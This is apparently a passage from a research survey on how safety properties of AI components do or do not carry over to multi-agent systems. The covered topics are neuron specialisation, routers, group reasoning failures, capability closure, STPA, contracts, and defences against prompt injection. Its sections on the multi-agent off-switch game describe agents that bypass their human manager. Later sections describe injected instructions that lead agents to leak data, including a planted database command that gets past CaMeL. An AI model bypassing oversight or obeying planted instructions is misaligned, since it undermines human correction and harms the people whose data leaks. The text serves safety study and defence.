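Here z is the neuron's activation, and L measures how strongly the model favours the original answer over the alternative one. A neuron scores highly only if it responds differently to the two problems and the answer depends on that response. The researchers compared the top 0.1% of neurons from each task (1,300 to 2,500 per task, depending on the model).

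Overlap here is the number of neurons on both lists divided by the number on at least one. It averaged 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Because the lists are equally long, tasks in the same domain share roughly 23% of their top neurons, and tasks in different domains about 6%. Grouping the tasks by overlap alone nearly recovered the four domains.

A second experiment tested whether the neurons affect performance. The researchers ran one task while setting the top neurons of another task to misleading values, the ones they would take on the alternative version of the problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 percentage points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 when they did not. Averaging model by model gives 23.5 and 2.7. Language was the most separate domain. Disrupting its neurons lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language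 tasks and by less than half a point on tasks in the other domains. In one demonstration, a model with its language neurons switched off correctly explained how heat weakens a rubber band, but in faulty grammar. With its physical reasoning neurons switched off, it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong.

The pattern does not seem to come from the wording of the tasks, since sorting them by prompt similarity recovered the domains much less well. GPT-2, an early model that can do the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones, showed only a division between language and everything else.

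The size of the effect is less certain, because misleading values do more damage than missing ones. When Han and colleagues instead set the neurons of one model to their average values, the loss of accuracy within formal reasoning shrank from 32.9 points to 8.0, and within physical reasoning from 14.9 to 1.8. The model could evidently manage most problems without those neurons' specific contribution. Specialisation is strongest among the highest-scoring neurons. Overlap within domains was 4.3 times the overlap across them for the top 0.1%, but only 1.4 times for the top 5%, although some of that decline is a mathematical consequence of longer lists. For social reasoning, the drop in accuracy was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. The six models have open weights, date from 2024 and early 2025, and have 24 to 123 billion parameters, so current frontier models may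 be organised differently.

None of this shows encapsulation. The study covers only feed-forward neurons and leaves out attention, which moves information between positions in the text. Each layer also works from a running representation that all the earlier layers have contributed to, so the specialised neurons probably have wide access to one another's results. They look like modules in Barrett and Kurzban's loose sense rather than Fodor's. The results also don't rule out a general-purpose centre. The brain network that Han and colleagues match with formal reasoning is active in many kinds of demanding task, so it is a reasonable candidate for such a centre in people.

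### Parts trained together and parts joined through text

A single model can already contain specialised parts. Han and colleagues suggest that neurons specialise because separate groups interfere less with each other, both while the model runs and while it learns. Unlike components that are joined later, these parts came to fit together through one training process. If the neurons that parse a sentence pass on something that the neurons for physical reasoning cannot use, the prediction gets worse and training adjusts both groups.

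A developer who connects a database, a search tool and three agents usually has no process for fitting them to one another. Training can teach a model to delegate and call tools in general, but it rarely teaches a sub-agent to report what a particular coordinator will need.

The channel between a sub-agent and its coordinator is also narrower than the one between layers of a model. A later layer receives what earlier layers computed, while the coordinator receives only what the sub-agent writes in its report. Part of this loss is an engineering choice. Each call to a model ordinarily encodes its whole prompt from scratch, even if another agent has just processed the same messages. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes a shared cache of encoded messages that any agent's call can draw on. The cached encodings sometimes produce different outputs from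 fresh ones, though further training can help the model match the original results. Agents can therefore exchange something richer than text, but the developer still selects which messages each agent sees, so a shared cache does not by itself end encapsulation.

Joining parts after they are built has advantages. Woodward and Cowie doubted that mental modules could evolve independently, but a developer can replace a retrieval store without retraining the model that uses it. Wheeler and Jeunen think this benefit justifies the coordination problems and the errors that spread between parts in a modular design. People can also read the messages between agents, whereas researchers needed thousands of matched problems to find which neurons a model uses for arithmetic.

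### Language agents and the global workspace

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *A Case for AI Consciousness*, argue that language agents already come close to the global workspace that Baars described. Their wider argument concerns consciousness, but it rests on claims about architecture that can be judged separately. They require four things of a workspace system:

- It has modules that work in parallel.
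- The modules' outputs compete to pass through a bottleneck into the workspace, and both the modules and the workspace's current contents influence which ones win.
- The workspace holds these contents and works on them, partly to make them consistent.
- It broadcasts the results back to enough of the modules.

The test case is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023 and populated with agents running on a language model. Each agent records its observations, beliefs and plans as sentences in a single "memory stream". When the agent has to act, a retrieval function ranks the entries by importance, recency and relevance, and passes the top ones to the model. The agent also draws general conclusions from recent entries and stores them in the stream.

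Like a workspace, the memory stream connects perception with action and revises its own contents. But everything the agent perceives goes into it, so nothing competes for entry, and the agent has no clearly separate modules working in parallel. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose adding competition and separate modules by changing only the scaffold. One module would handle perception, another beliefs, and a third desires and plans. A competition function would then admit, for example, 50 items at a time, made up of the ten most salient observations and 40 beliefs, desires and plans chosen by importance, relevance and recency.

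This looks feasible. The workspace would broadcast to the belief module and to the module for desires and plans, while the perception module would only send information. But the competition function scores items one at a time, so this workspace, like Baars's, could miss two facts that matter only together.

Coding agents like those described earlier resemble a workspace less than Smallville's agents do. The coordinator's context collects reports from many sub-agents, but an ordinary sub-agent never receives that context, so the system gathers information without broadcasting it. In other teams, members message each other directly, an arrangement that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini call "pairwise" and contrast with a workspace. Whether a language agent has anything like a workspace therefore depends more on its scaffold than on its model.

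### Routing requests between models

A system that contains several models needs a way to decide which one handles a request, much as Fodor's triangle and square modules needed something to sort the shapes. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that does this in a widely used product. When GPT-5 launched in August 2025, it combined a fast model for most questions with a slower reasoning model for hard ones. The router chose between them based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on signals that included when users switched models by hand, which responses they preferred, and measured correctness. Smaller versions took over when a user reached a usage limit. Fortune (2025), covering a backlash against the router, counted five underlying variants. At launch, OpenAI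 already planned to merge the models' abilities into a single model.

The choice of model often decides whether the answer is right. On 61.5% of questions in tests for *LLM Router* (2026), some models in a pool of leading systems answered correctly and others did not. *The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates that a perfect router would make 54% fewer errors on average than the best single model.

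Real routers fall far short of that. *The Routing Plateau* (Lu, Zhang et al., 2026) compared 21 routing methods on five benchmarks. The best configurations scored 10.6 to 29.4 percentage points below an oracle that always picks a model with a correct answer if there is one. On a benchmark with nine models, the leading methods reached about 68% against the oracle's 83%. No deployed router could match the oracle, because it chooses after seeing the answers. But luck explains little of the gap, since 93% of it remained when the researchers judged each model by a majority of ten attempts instead of one. Training eight routers on about ten times as much data, with larger and better-adapted encoders, improved them by only 1.24 points on average.

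The errors are concentrated on requests that few models can handle. On the same benchmark, questions that at most three of the nine models answered correctly made up 14% of the total but accounted for 65% of the gap. The routers tended to choose models that are strong overall, even when a weaker one was right. *LLMRouterBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in a pool of 20 small models. On questions that no more than three models got right, two leading routers picked a correct model 24.6% and 23.2% of the time, compared with at most 15% for a random choice. The best routers did about as well as always using the strongest model for each dataset, which suggests that routers mostly learn broad categories, such as mathematics or code.

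The best routing methods that Li, Zhang and colleagues tested still improved accuracy by up to 4% over GPT-5 alone, or matched it at up to 31.7% lower cost. OpenRouter's commercial router scored 24.7% below GPT-5, but it chose from a different set of models, which may partly explain the gap.

These findings fit the prediction that some inputs will go to the wrong module. They don't confirm its more specific claim that errors should be most common for inputs that look like one kind of thing but are another, because a question that few models can answer need not be misleading in that way. The benchmarks also score answers as right or wrong, so they cannot show whether misrouting weakens a safeguard.

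### The hidden-profile experiment

Cheng's rats had the information they needed but did not combine it. Social psychologists use a comparable test for groups, the hidden profile, which Stasser and Titus introduced in 1985. All members share some facts that favour the wrong option, and each also holds private facts that make the right option clear only when the group pools them. A 2012 meta-analysis, described in *Consilience* (2026), found that human groups spend much more of their discussion on shared facts than on private ones, and choose correctly less often than groups whose members all have every fact.

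Anthropic ran this test on its own models in August 2026. Groups of four agents discussed a choice between two options, in scenarios such as hiring, investing or buying property, and then voted. A group succeeded if a majority voted for the better option. Over 400 runs per model, groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents succeeded about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models succeeded between 17% and 36% of the time. A single agent that had all the facts chose the better option close to 100% of the time.

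Most models' groups did worse than chance, since a coin toss would have been right half the time. Giving one agent all the facts removed nearly all the errors, which suggests that dividing the information caused them, rather than poor reasoning. A shortage of compute is an unlikely explanation, since four agents discussed a decision that the single agent made alone. The result has the structure of a composition failure, because the group can go wrong even when each agent discusses and votes as instructed. The error here was a poor investment choice rather than a safety breach, but a group could miss a safety warning in the same way.

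Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) found in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* that groups of LLM agents often choose wrongly when the relevant facts are split among them. In one of their 65 tasks, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. Only one agent is told that the river is just below the bridge, and only one other is told that a dam upstream is about to release water. The bridge is ruled out only when these two facts are combined. Similarly, two other private facts, about a supply truck and a fire, together count against the tunnel. Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for single agents given all the facts.

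The agents could use the private facts once they had them. On 18 of the tasks, groups of GPT-4.1 agents succeeded 3.7% of the time in ordinary discussion and 92.6% when the experimenters made every agent disclose everything in the first round. Asking agents to share all their information helped less. In a separate test on three tasks, it raised accuracy to 46.7%, compared with 73.3% for single agents given all the facts. Larger groups tended to do worse, and discussion among seven agents brought almost no improvement, although the tasks also differed between group sizes.

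The two studies differ on whether better models solve the problem. Li, Naito and Shirado found that neither a model's size nor its accuracy when working alone reliably predicted how well it did in groups. Anthropic reports that performance rises with model intelligence, and Mythos 5's lead supports this at the top of the range. Since single agents scored near the ceiling in Anthropic's test, Mythos 5's advantage must come more from exchanging information than from solving the task itself.

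These rates don't estimate how often working teams fail, because the experimenters built the tasks so that the shared facts would mislead. The agents also talked as equals, with no coordinator to question each one in turn. Anthropic warns against simply making agents more willing to believe a lone dissenter, which would make them easier to deceive.

Changing the procedure is another option. Li, Naito and Shirado had each agent share one or two relevant facts and give a reason why the leading option might be wrong, for two rounds. The agents then summarised the strongest evidence and the remaining uncertainty before they voted. Accuracy for three models rose from 4–17% to 73–80%, even though nobody told the agents that their information differed.

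## When safety guarantees for the parts carry over to the whole

Suppose a company lets three AI agents buy supplies. Each agent may spend up to $100, and the company wants the three together to spend no more than $200. If each agent spends $90, all three stay within their own limits, but together they spend $270. Testing the agents in pairs would not reveal the problem, since any two spend only $180.

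If every agent obeys a ban on paying suppliers who are not on an approved list, the whole system obeys it too, because the agents make all of the system's payments. This makes the ban a compositional property, meaning that the whole must have it if every part does. A $200 spending limit for the system is not compositional when each agent's only rule is a $100 limit. Developers who test components one at a time therefore need to know which of their safety properties are compositional.

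### Capabilities that exist only in combination

Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, describes mathematically how a team can do something that none of its members can. The model has a set V of capabilities, such as searching for flights, and a set of rules. A rule (S, T) means that anyone who has every capability in S also gains those in T. The closure of a set A, written cl(A), contains everything reachable from A. To compute it, start with C₀ = A and apply the rules repeatedly until nothing new appears:

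Cᵢ₊₁ = Cᵢ ∪ {everything in T, for each rule (S, T) with S ⊆ Cᵢ}

Spera's harmless example is a travel service with twelve capabilities. Booking a flight makes travel insurance available, and booking a hotel makes recommendations for local activities available. The service can issue an itinerary only if it can book both a flight and a hotel, and it can offer a discounted package only if it has both bookings and the insurance. Give one agent flight booking and another hotel booking, and the closures are:

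cl({flight}) = {flight, insurance}

cl({hotel}) = {hotel, activities}

cl({flight, hotel}) = {flight, hotel, insurance, activities, itinerary, package}

The pair can produce an itinerary and a package, which neither agent can do alone. The gain can be much larger. An agent that starts with only the ability to interpret a customer's request reaches four of the twelve capabilities, and an agent that starts with only the ability to look up the customer's profile reaches one, but together they reach all twelve.

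Let F be the set of forbidden capabilities. A set of capabilities A is safe if cl(A) contains nothing in F. Spera proves that two safe sets can have an unsafe union, using only three capabilities. Suppose u₁ and u₂ together give a forbidden capability f. An agent with only one of them cannot reach f, but a team with both can. For instance, u₁ might be reading a customer database, u₂ sending e-mail outside the company, and f leaking customers' data.

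The failure requires a rule with more than one prerequisite. If every rule had just one, any chain leading to f would start from a single capability, and the agent holding it could already reach f alone. The purchasing agents are another example, since the rule for breaking the system's limit requires all three $90 purchases. Misusers can exploit such gaps deliberately by combining individually safe responses into something harmful, as Großmann notes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026).

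### Is the theorem trivial?

Spera largely accepts the obvious objection that everyone already knows two harmless things can be dangerous together. He acknowledges that logicians know the same pattern and that security researchers have studied for decades how attackers combine permissions. His follow-up, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026), translates the model into Datalog, a simple logical language for querying databases. This reduces the proof to one rule, "p₁ and p₂ imply q", and Spera concludes that the same failure arises in any system with such rules.

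The objection is right that the theorem shows only that unsafe combinations can exist, not that any particular system contains one. Spera also goes too far when he writes that better component design cannot fix the failure. A company can rule out the leak by checking each agent separately to ensure that none can send external e-mail. However, this also prevents the agents from sending legitimate external messages.

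The method is more useful than the theorem. A developer can pool the capabilities of a proposed team, compute one closure and check whether it contains anything forbidden. The time this takes grows linearly with the size of the rule set. Spera also defines minimal unsafe sets, which are sets of capabilities that reach something forbidden but become safe if any one capability is removed. A team of individually safe agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of these sets. A designer can use the list of these sets to see which capabilities to keep apart, but the list may be very long. If a forbidden capability has ten prerequisites, and each prerequisite has its own two tools that can supply it, there are at least 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal unsafe sets.

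Two of the paper's secondary results are wrong, though neither affects the main theorem. Deciding whether a given set is minimal and unsafe takes only one closure for the whole set and one more for each capability removed, but Spera asserts that the problem is coNP-complete, which would make a fast general method very unlikely. He also asserts that adding capabilities brings diminishing returns, and uses this to guarantee that a simple step-by-step method will choose a nearly optimal set of new ones. But in his own three-capability example, adding u₂ to nothing gains one capability, while adding it to u₁ gains two, u₂ and f.

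Spera found that 42.6% of 900 sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks included a step that needs several earlier results jointly (47.4% in one benchmark and 36.5% in the other). This figure is related to how often real systems contain forbidden combinations, but does not measure it directly. On tasks with such steps and delays between tools, an ordinary workflow planner started a step before all its prerequisites were ready 38.2% of the time. Spera's planner never did, because it cannot apply a rule until all the prerequisites are ready.

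These figures suggest that joint prerequisites are common. They don't show how often such prerequisites lead to anything dangerous, because the study did not mark any capability as forbidden. Even as a measure of joint prerequisites, the 42.6% is uncertain. It depends on an automatic labelling rule, and the reported agreement of 0.81 doesn't measure that rule's accuracy, because it compares two human annotators on a sample from one benchmark. The follow-up paper also attributes the same percentage to sessions from a "Telco deployment", so the origin of the data is unclear.

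The method also depends on people to write the rules, and it misses a dangerous combination if nobody has written the relevant rule. The model also assumes that adding a capability can never make a system safer. This works for hazards such as data leaks, but not for safeguards such as a checker that blocks bad payments. Removing the checker only takes a capability away, so under the model the removal can never create a new danger.

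### Agents that accept correction only when alone

A group can gain a dangerous capability that none of its members has, and it can also lose a safe property that all of them have. Anderson (2026), in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, gives corrigibility, an agent's willingness to accept human correction or shutdown, as an example of the second problem. (Consistency is another, since a group of people with consistent views can vote for conclusions that contradict one another.)

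*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) contains the formal result about corrigibility. It starts from a 2017 model by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, in which one agent can act at once, wait for one human's decision, or switch itself off. Acting has a value u that the human knows and the agent doesn't, and switching off is worth 0. An agent is corrigible if it expects waiting to be at least as good as either alternative.

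Waiting lets the human stop a harmful action, but a human who makes mistakes may also stop a good one. In the model, the human approves an action with probability e^(u/β) / (e^(u/β) + 1), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the agent's belief about u follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², it is corrigible exactly when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

In other words, the agent defers when it is unsure enough about the action and trusts the human's judgement enough.

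Agrawal and colleagues then consider two agents that each run an advertising campaign under the same marketing manager. Each agent can launch its campaign without asking, wait for the manager, or scrap it for good. Each believes that its own campaign's value has a mean of 0.48 and the other's a mean of −0.48, both with a variance of 1. β is also 1, so the threshold is 0.5, and each agent is corrigible when the other has scrapped its campaign. If both campaigns run, they split the budget and the joint profit is 0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂. Each cell below gives the profit agent 1 expects, then the profit agent 2 expects.

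| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents plan to wait, agent 1 does slightly better by launching instead (0.41 against 0.39). Once agent 1 launches, agent 2 also does better by launching (0.10 against 0.03). Neither then has a reason to change, and launching together is the only stable pair of choices in the table. Both agents therefore bypass the manager, although each expects a lower profit than if both had waited.

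This happens because waiting gives the manager a new way to make a mistake. If agent 1 waits while agent 2 launches, the manager may run only campaign 2, which agent 1 expects to lose money. Agent 1's decision therefore depends on how much its campaign adds once campaign 2 is running, which is (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂). If its beliefs about the two campaigns are independent, this quantity has a mean of 0.384 and a variance of 0.32. The threshold falls to 0.16, and agent 1 is now too confident to wait.

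If the joint profit were u₁ + u₂, each campaign would add the same amount whatever the other agent did. Agrawal and colleagues prove that, in this case, a group of any size is corrigible if each agent is corrigible alone. But even a small interaction between the campaigns can break this guarantee. With the same variance and β, an agent that expects an average value of 0.4 is corrigible alone. If running both campaigns brings a bonus of 0.15, the average value of launching rises to 0.55 when the other agent launches, and the agent stops deferring.

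The theorem assumes that the agents choose at the same moment, cannot communicate, have fixed beliefs, and know each other's beliefs. It also assumes that they expect the manager to make mistakes. If the manager always chose the best available option, waiting would be at least as good as any alternative for both agents, whatever they believed about the campaigns. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, an essay on LessWrong, shows that even the single-agent result can fail if the game repeats, the human is not fully rational, or asking for feedback reduces the payoff. The theorem is about ideal decision-makers, so it doesn't show how often language models would behave this way.

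An earlier version of the paper by Agrawal and colleagues describes two AI systems, owned by rival countries, that detect a threat to undersea cables. Each can respond at once or wait for its government. Each scores 6 if both wait and 3 if both act, but a system that waits while the other acts scores only 2. Each would wait if the other were switched off. When both are running, they can settle on either both waiting or both acting, depending on what each expects the other to do. The definition of group corrigibility counts this as a failure because they could both act, even though both waiting is also possible and would be better.

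A purchasing agent would spend its $90 whether or not the others existed, and the harm comes from their combined spending. An advertising agent, however, changes its behaviour because of its partner. If it was instructed always to ask the manager, it has disobeyed, so this is not strictly a composition failure. Testing the agent alone did not reveal how it would act with a partner.

### Accidents with no broken part

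Safety engineers faced a similar problem before AI agents existed. Nancy Leveson developed an accident model called STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). As *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) summarises it, most accidents in complex systems that rely on software begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control rather than a broken component. A method that looks only for broken components will therefore miss the causes of many accidents.

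STPA, the hazard analysis method built on STAMP, starts from the losses an organisation wants to avoid and works back to the system states that could cause them. For the purchasing agents, the loss is spending more than the company can afford, and the hazardous state is a total commitment above $200. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains that analysts can invert a hazard to get a safety constraint. Here the constraint is that total commitments must never exceed $200.

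The analyst then asks when each action by which one part of the system controls another would be unsafe. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the possibilities: a controller may fail to take a necessary action, take a harmful one, act at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continue for the wrong length of time. A $90 order is harmful if the other agents have already committed $180. The analysis shows that no agent could have avoided this mistake, even though each works correctly, because none receives feedback about what the others have committed.

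*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) applies this thinking to AI agents. It contrasts the "person approach" to human error, which blames and retrains the individual, with the "system approach", which accepts that errors will happen and changes the surroundings to prevent or contain them. In AI, the person approach corresponds to training the model further. Bellay and colleagues want developers to work on the interfaces as well.

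In one of their examples, an agent must not target civilians but may carry out "look" and "shoot" as separate actions. Each action is acceptable alone, but the sequence breaks the policy. They suggest adding a planning stage in which the agent considers the consequences of all its proposed actions together. They also suggest restricting an agent's inputs and outputs to a narrow formal language so that outside software can check them. For the purchasing agents, a planning stage would help only if it covered all three agents' plans together, since each plan passes on its own.

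Their paper is a short research proposal without experiments. Most of the weaknesses it lists, such as inventing facts or losing track of instructions, are faults in individual agents. It is therefore more relevant to how a sound system could tolerate faulty parts than to how sound parts combine into a faulty system. Both questions matter, because a system can be safe even if some of its parts are not.

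*Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to a composite AI system in which a language model helps engineers analyse hazards. Two of the hazards it finds would not show up in a test of the model alone. The model's written principles can change between two runs, and a report can be e-mailed before anyone has resolved its validation errors. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends the method for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that any such analysis covers only part of the real system. The more detailed the analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for proof of safety.

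### Contracts between components

Assume-guarantee reasoning uses facts about a system's parts to prove that the whole system is safe. Each component gets a contract with an assumption about what its surroundings will provide and a guarantee about what it will do in return. In an example from *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026), a customer service agent assumes that a policy service supplies valid authorisation information, and guarantees that it will issue refunds only within the authorised limit. The contract applies to the agent's sequence of tool calls, which software can record without interpreting the model's internal computation.

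*Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) requires that the guarantees in the components' contracts together imply the safety property of the whole. Checking this would have exposed the purchasing problem before anyone ran the agents, because three limits of $100 allow a total of $300, which is over the $200 limit. Three limits of $66 would pass the check, since they add up to $198.

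Each component must also meet its guarantee, assuming the others meet theirs. This reasoning can be sound, although it sounds circular, if each component's next step depends only on what the others have done so far. At the first moment any component broke its guarantee, the others would all have kept theirs until then, so its assumption would have been true and its guarantee should have held. A first breach is therefore impossible, so no component ever breaks its guarantee.

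The advertising agents fail this test because the single-agent result assumes that the other campaign is off, which is false once both agents are running. Replacing that assumption with "the other agent waits" doesn't help, because agent 1 would still rather launch.

Fixed shares can be wasteful. If each agent gets $66, one that needs $90 has to stop even if the others need nothing. A shared record of the remaining budget is more flexible, but its contract has to require that it handle one request at a time and reserve the money before an agent places an order. Otherwise, three agents could read the record at the same moment, each see $200 available, and each spend $90, for a total of $270.

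A contract also needs something to enforce it, such as a payment tool that rejects orders over the limit. If the guarantee depends on the model's behaviour instead, the developer can at best estimate how often it holds, and failure rates can add up across components. If each of 20 components breaks its guarantee in at most 1% of runs, up to 20% of runs could include a broken guarantee. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues for contracts that treat guarantees as probabilities.

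Finally, the contracts have to describe the world correctly. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives the example of a payment recorded as within budget even though the service charged extra fees. The agent complied with its contract, but the company still paid too much. A proof can show that the system matches its description, but checking that the description is accurate requires evidence from outside the proof. Such evidence is also needed to find interactions that the description leaves out, such as two agents editing the same file.

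Safety guarantees for the parts carry over to the whole when they together imply the property we want the whole to have, hold while the other parts are running, are reliably enforced, and cover every way the parts affect one another. These conditions are realistic for spending limits, file permissions and approved suppliers, but much harder to meet for honesty or good judgement, because nobody can state those properties precisely enough to check what they imply.

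Großmann concludes that developers have to establish alignment again at each level, from the model to the group to the society it operates in. This is sensible for broad notions of alignment, but his statement that "alignment does not compose" is too sweeping for narrow properties such as obeying a ban on certain suppliers. He also acknowledges that none of the group experiments he cites, including Shen and colleagues' comparison of teams with lone agents, established that the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand.

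### Carrying test results through a system

Much of the evidence about AI components consists of test scores, not proofs. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes a way to carry these scores through a system as developers build it. The basic unit is a safety assertion, a machine-readable record of the property tested, the method of measurement, the result and the test conditions. It also includes a digital fingerprint of the exact component, so nobody can reuse the result for a different version.

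A "composition calculus" then derives new assertions from old ones with three operations:

- Propagation updates an assertion when a component changes. It may have to change the kind of claim as well as the number. A dataset may contain no personal information, for example, but a model trained on data raises the separate question of what it has memorised, so the new assertion is a score from attacks that try to find out.
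- Aggregation combines assertions about parallel components. If two models with robustness scores of 0.8 and 0.6 vote on an answer, Zhao suggests giving the pair the lower score, 0.6.
- Dependency makes one claim conditional on others. A chatbot counts as truthful only if its data are accurate and its search component finds the right documents.

Zhao illustrates the calculus with a chatbot that retrieves documents before it answers. Its original 8,000 documents have an accuracy score of 0.95, and the developers add 2,000 from a less reliable source with a score of 0.80. Propagation takes the weighted average:

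(0.95 × 8,000 + 0.80 × 2,000) / 10,000 = 0.92

The new score comes with a record of the two assertions that support it. After training the search component, the pipeline checks that training finished properly and rejects any performance score for a model that fails this check. An automated gate then compares all the assertions with the developers' safety policy and blocks any release that doesn't meet it.

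The bookkeeping is useful because it shows which results are out of date after a change. But the calculus applies whatever rules its users choose, without proving that they are valid. The average of 0.92 describes the documents, not the answers, so if customers ask mostly about topics covered by the new documents, the relevant accuracy is closer to 0.80.

Using the lowest individual score as the score for a group of voting models can also overestimate the group's accuracy. Suppose three models each answer 60% of inputs correctly. If exactly two of them are wrong whenever any of them is, the majority is right on only 40% of inputs. The definition of truthfulness leaves a similar gap, because a chatbot can retrieve an accurate document and still misreport it.

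In the last stage of Zhao's invented example, a monitoring service measures the finished chatbot directly by checking a sample of its live answers. The error rate rises from 2% to 5% as customers move to topics that the documents cover poorly. The policy triggers an alert when errors reach 3% and restores the previous version when they exceed 4%. The documents have not changed, so their accuracy score would still be 0.92.

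## Errors that enter through tools and memory

The parts of an AI agent mostly exchange ordinary text, which is harder for software to check than a contract or a test score. The receiving model has to infer who wrote the text, whether it has any authority and whether it is true. If it gets any of these wrong, one component's accurate output can lead another to do harm.

### What comes back from a tool and from memory

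To call a tool, the model writes a request. The scaffold runs the tool, adds the output to the context with a label marking it as a tool result, and calls the model again. The model then works from a single stream of text that contains the operator's instructions, the user's request, its own earlier reasoning and the tool's output, such as a supplier's web page.

Each label stands for a role, such as user or tool. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes each role's authority. The operator's instructions outrank the user's, and the model should treat a tool's output as information, never as instructions. However, the label is only part of the stream, so it guides the model but can't guarantee that the model respects these roles.

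An agent's memory works in a cycle of writing, summarising and retrieving. Messages and tool outputs pile up in the context as the agent works, and it may save some of its results to files. When the context nears its limit, the scaffold asks the model for a summary, discards the old context and starts a new one from the summary, a step developers call compaction. Afterwards the agent can retrieve what it saved by reading its files or searching a store, but everything else usually survives only in the summary. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* that most widely used coding agents handle long tasks this way.

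Text from memory is as hard to judge as text from a tool. A line in a summary may come from the user, a web page or a guess the model made hours earlier, and the reader cannot tell what the summariser left out.

### Data read as an instruction

In a prompt injection, somebody places a command in material that an agent will read, such as a web page or a database entry, to get the agent to carry it out. Developers train models to resist this. When Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page containing a plain injection, it succeeded in at most 2% of attempts against every model except one small open model, against which it succeeded in 26%.

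A model can resist a command in a tool's output either because it recognises that the command came from a tool, whatever its wording, or because it matches the command to a kind of attack from its training. Matching gives little protection against new kinds of attack. Ye and colleagues suspect that current defences depend on this matching, because human testers still get past models with near-perfect benchmark scores almost every time.

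Researchers wrapped the same passages of web text in five different role labels and trained a simple classifier to recover the label from a model's internal activations. Since the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label. When they applied it to a correctly labelled conversation about gardening, it gave passages of the model's own reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The figure was 83% without any labels and 85% when the whole conversation was labelled as the user's words. The model's internal representation depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label. Across 1,000 attempted prompt injections, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion of style with role was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

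An ordinary prompt injection is not a composition failure by the novelty test, because a model that follows instructions in a tool's output violates its own specification. A chat model without tools can make the same mistake when a user pastes in a document, but it can only write a bad answer. Tools make the failure more frequent, because they bring in strangers' text that no user has read, and more severe, because they let the model act on that text.

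### Separating control from data

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, does not rely on the model to distinguish instructions from data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its three parts. A privileged model sees the user's request but no untrusted content, and writes a plan. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted content and extracts or summarises what the plan needs. An interpreter runs the plan, records where each value came from, and checks a security policy before every tool call.

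Suppose a user asks for a summary of some meeting notes to be sent to Julie. The plan is a short program that fetches the notes, has the quarantined model summarise them and sends Julie the result. A command hidden in the notes might distort the summary, but it cannot make the program message anyone else, because the program contains no such step. The policy guards against misuse of the existing steps, for example by blocking the program from sending private data to anyone who lacks permission to read it.

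The protection slows agents down and reduces the number of tasks they complete. In the *ToolFence* (2026) comparison, CaMeL ran much more slowly than lighter defences because a task can require writing a program, rewriting it after errors and making extra model calls. In tests for *AutoDojo* (2026), attacks rarely succeeded against CaMeL and similar defences, but agents completed between about a quarter and two-thirds of their harmless tasks, depending on the model and the defence. With no defence, one of the models, Gemini 2.5 Flash, completed 63% of its tasks, and 50% of the attacks on it succeeded.

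CaMeL's guarantee also may not hold for a team of agents, even when each agent has its own CaMeL. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) built a team of three such agents: a coordinator, an agent that queries a database and an agent that sends messages. They planted an instruction in the database, and the user asked the team to send Julie a summary of job applicants. The planners of the coordinator and the database agent never read the instruction, so their programs did not change. But the coordinator put the summary, which contained the instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user. The messaging agent's planner therefore read the instruction as a command and added a step that sent the applicants' data to an outsider.

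This is a composition failure in the strict sense, because every agent followed a program based only on the request it had received, which is all that CaMeL guarantees. A single CaMeL agent with both tools should have been safe, since its only planner would never have seen the database's contents. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, that the guarantee fails in any hierarchy of two or more such agents that contains a tool with untrusted output.

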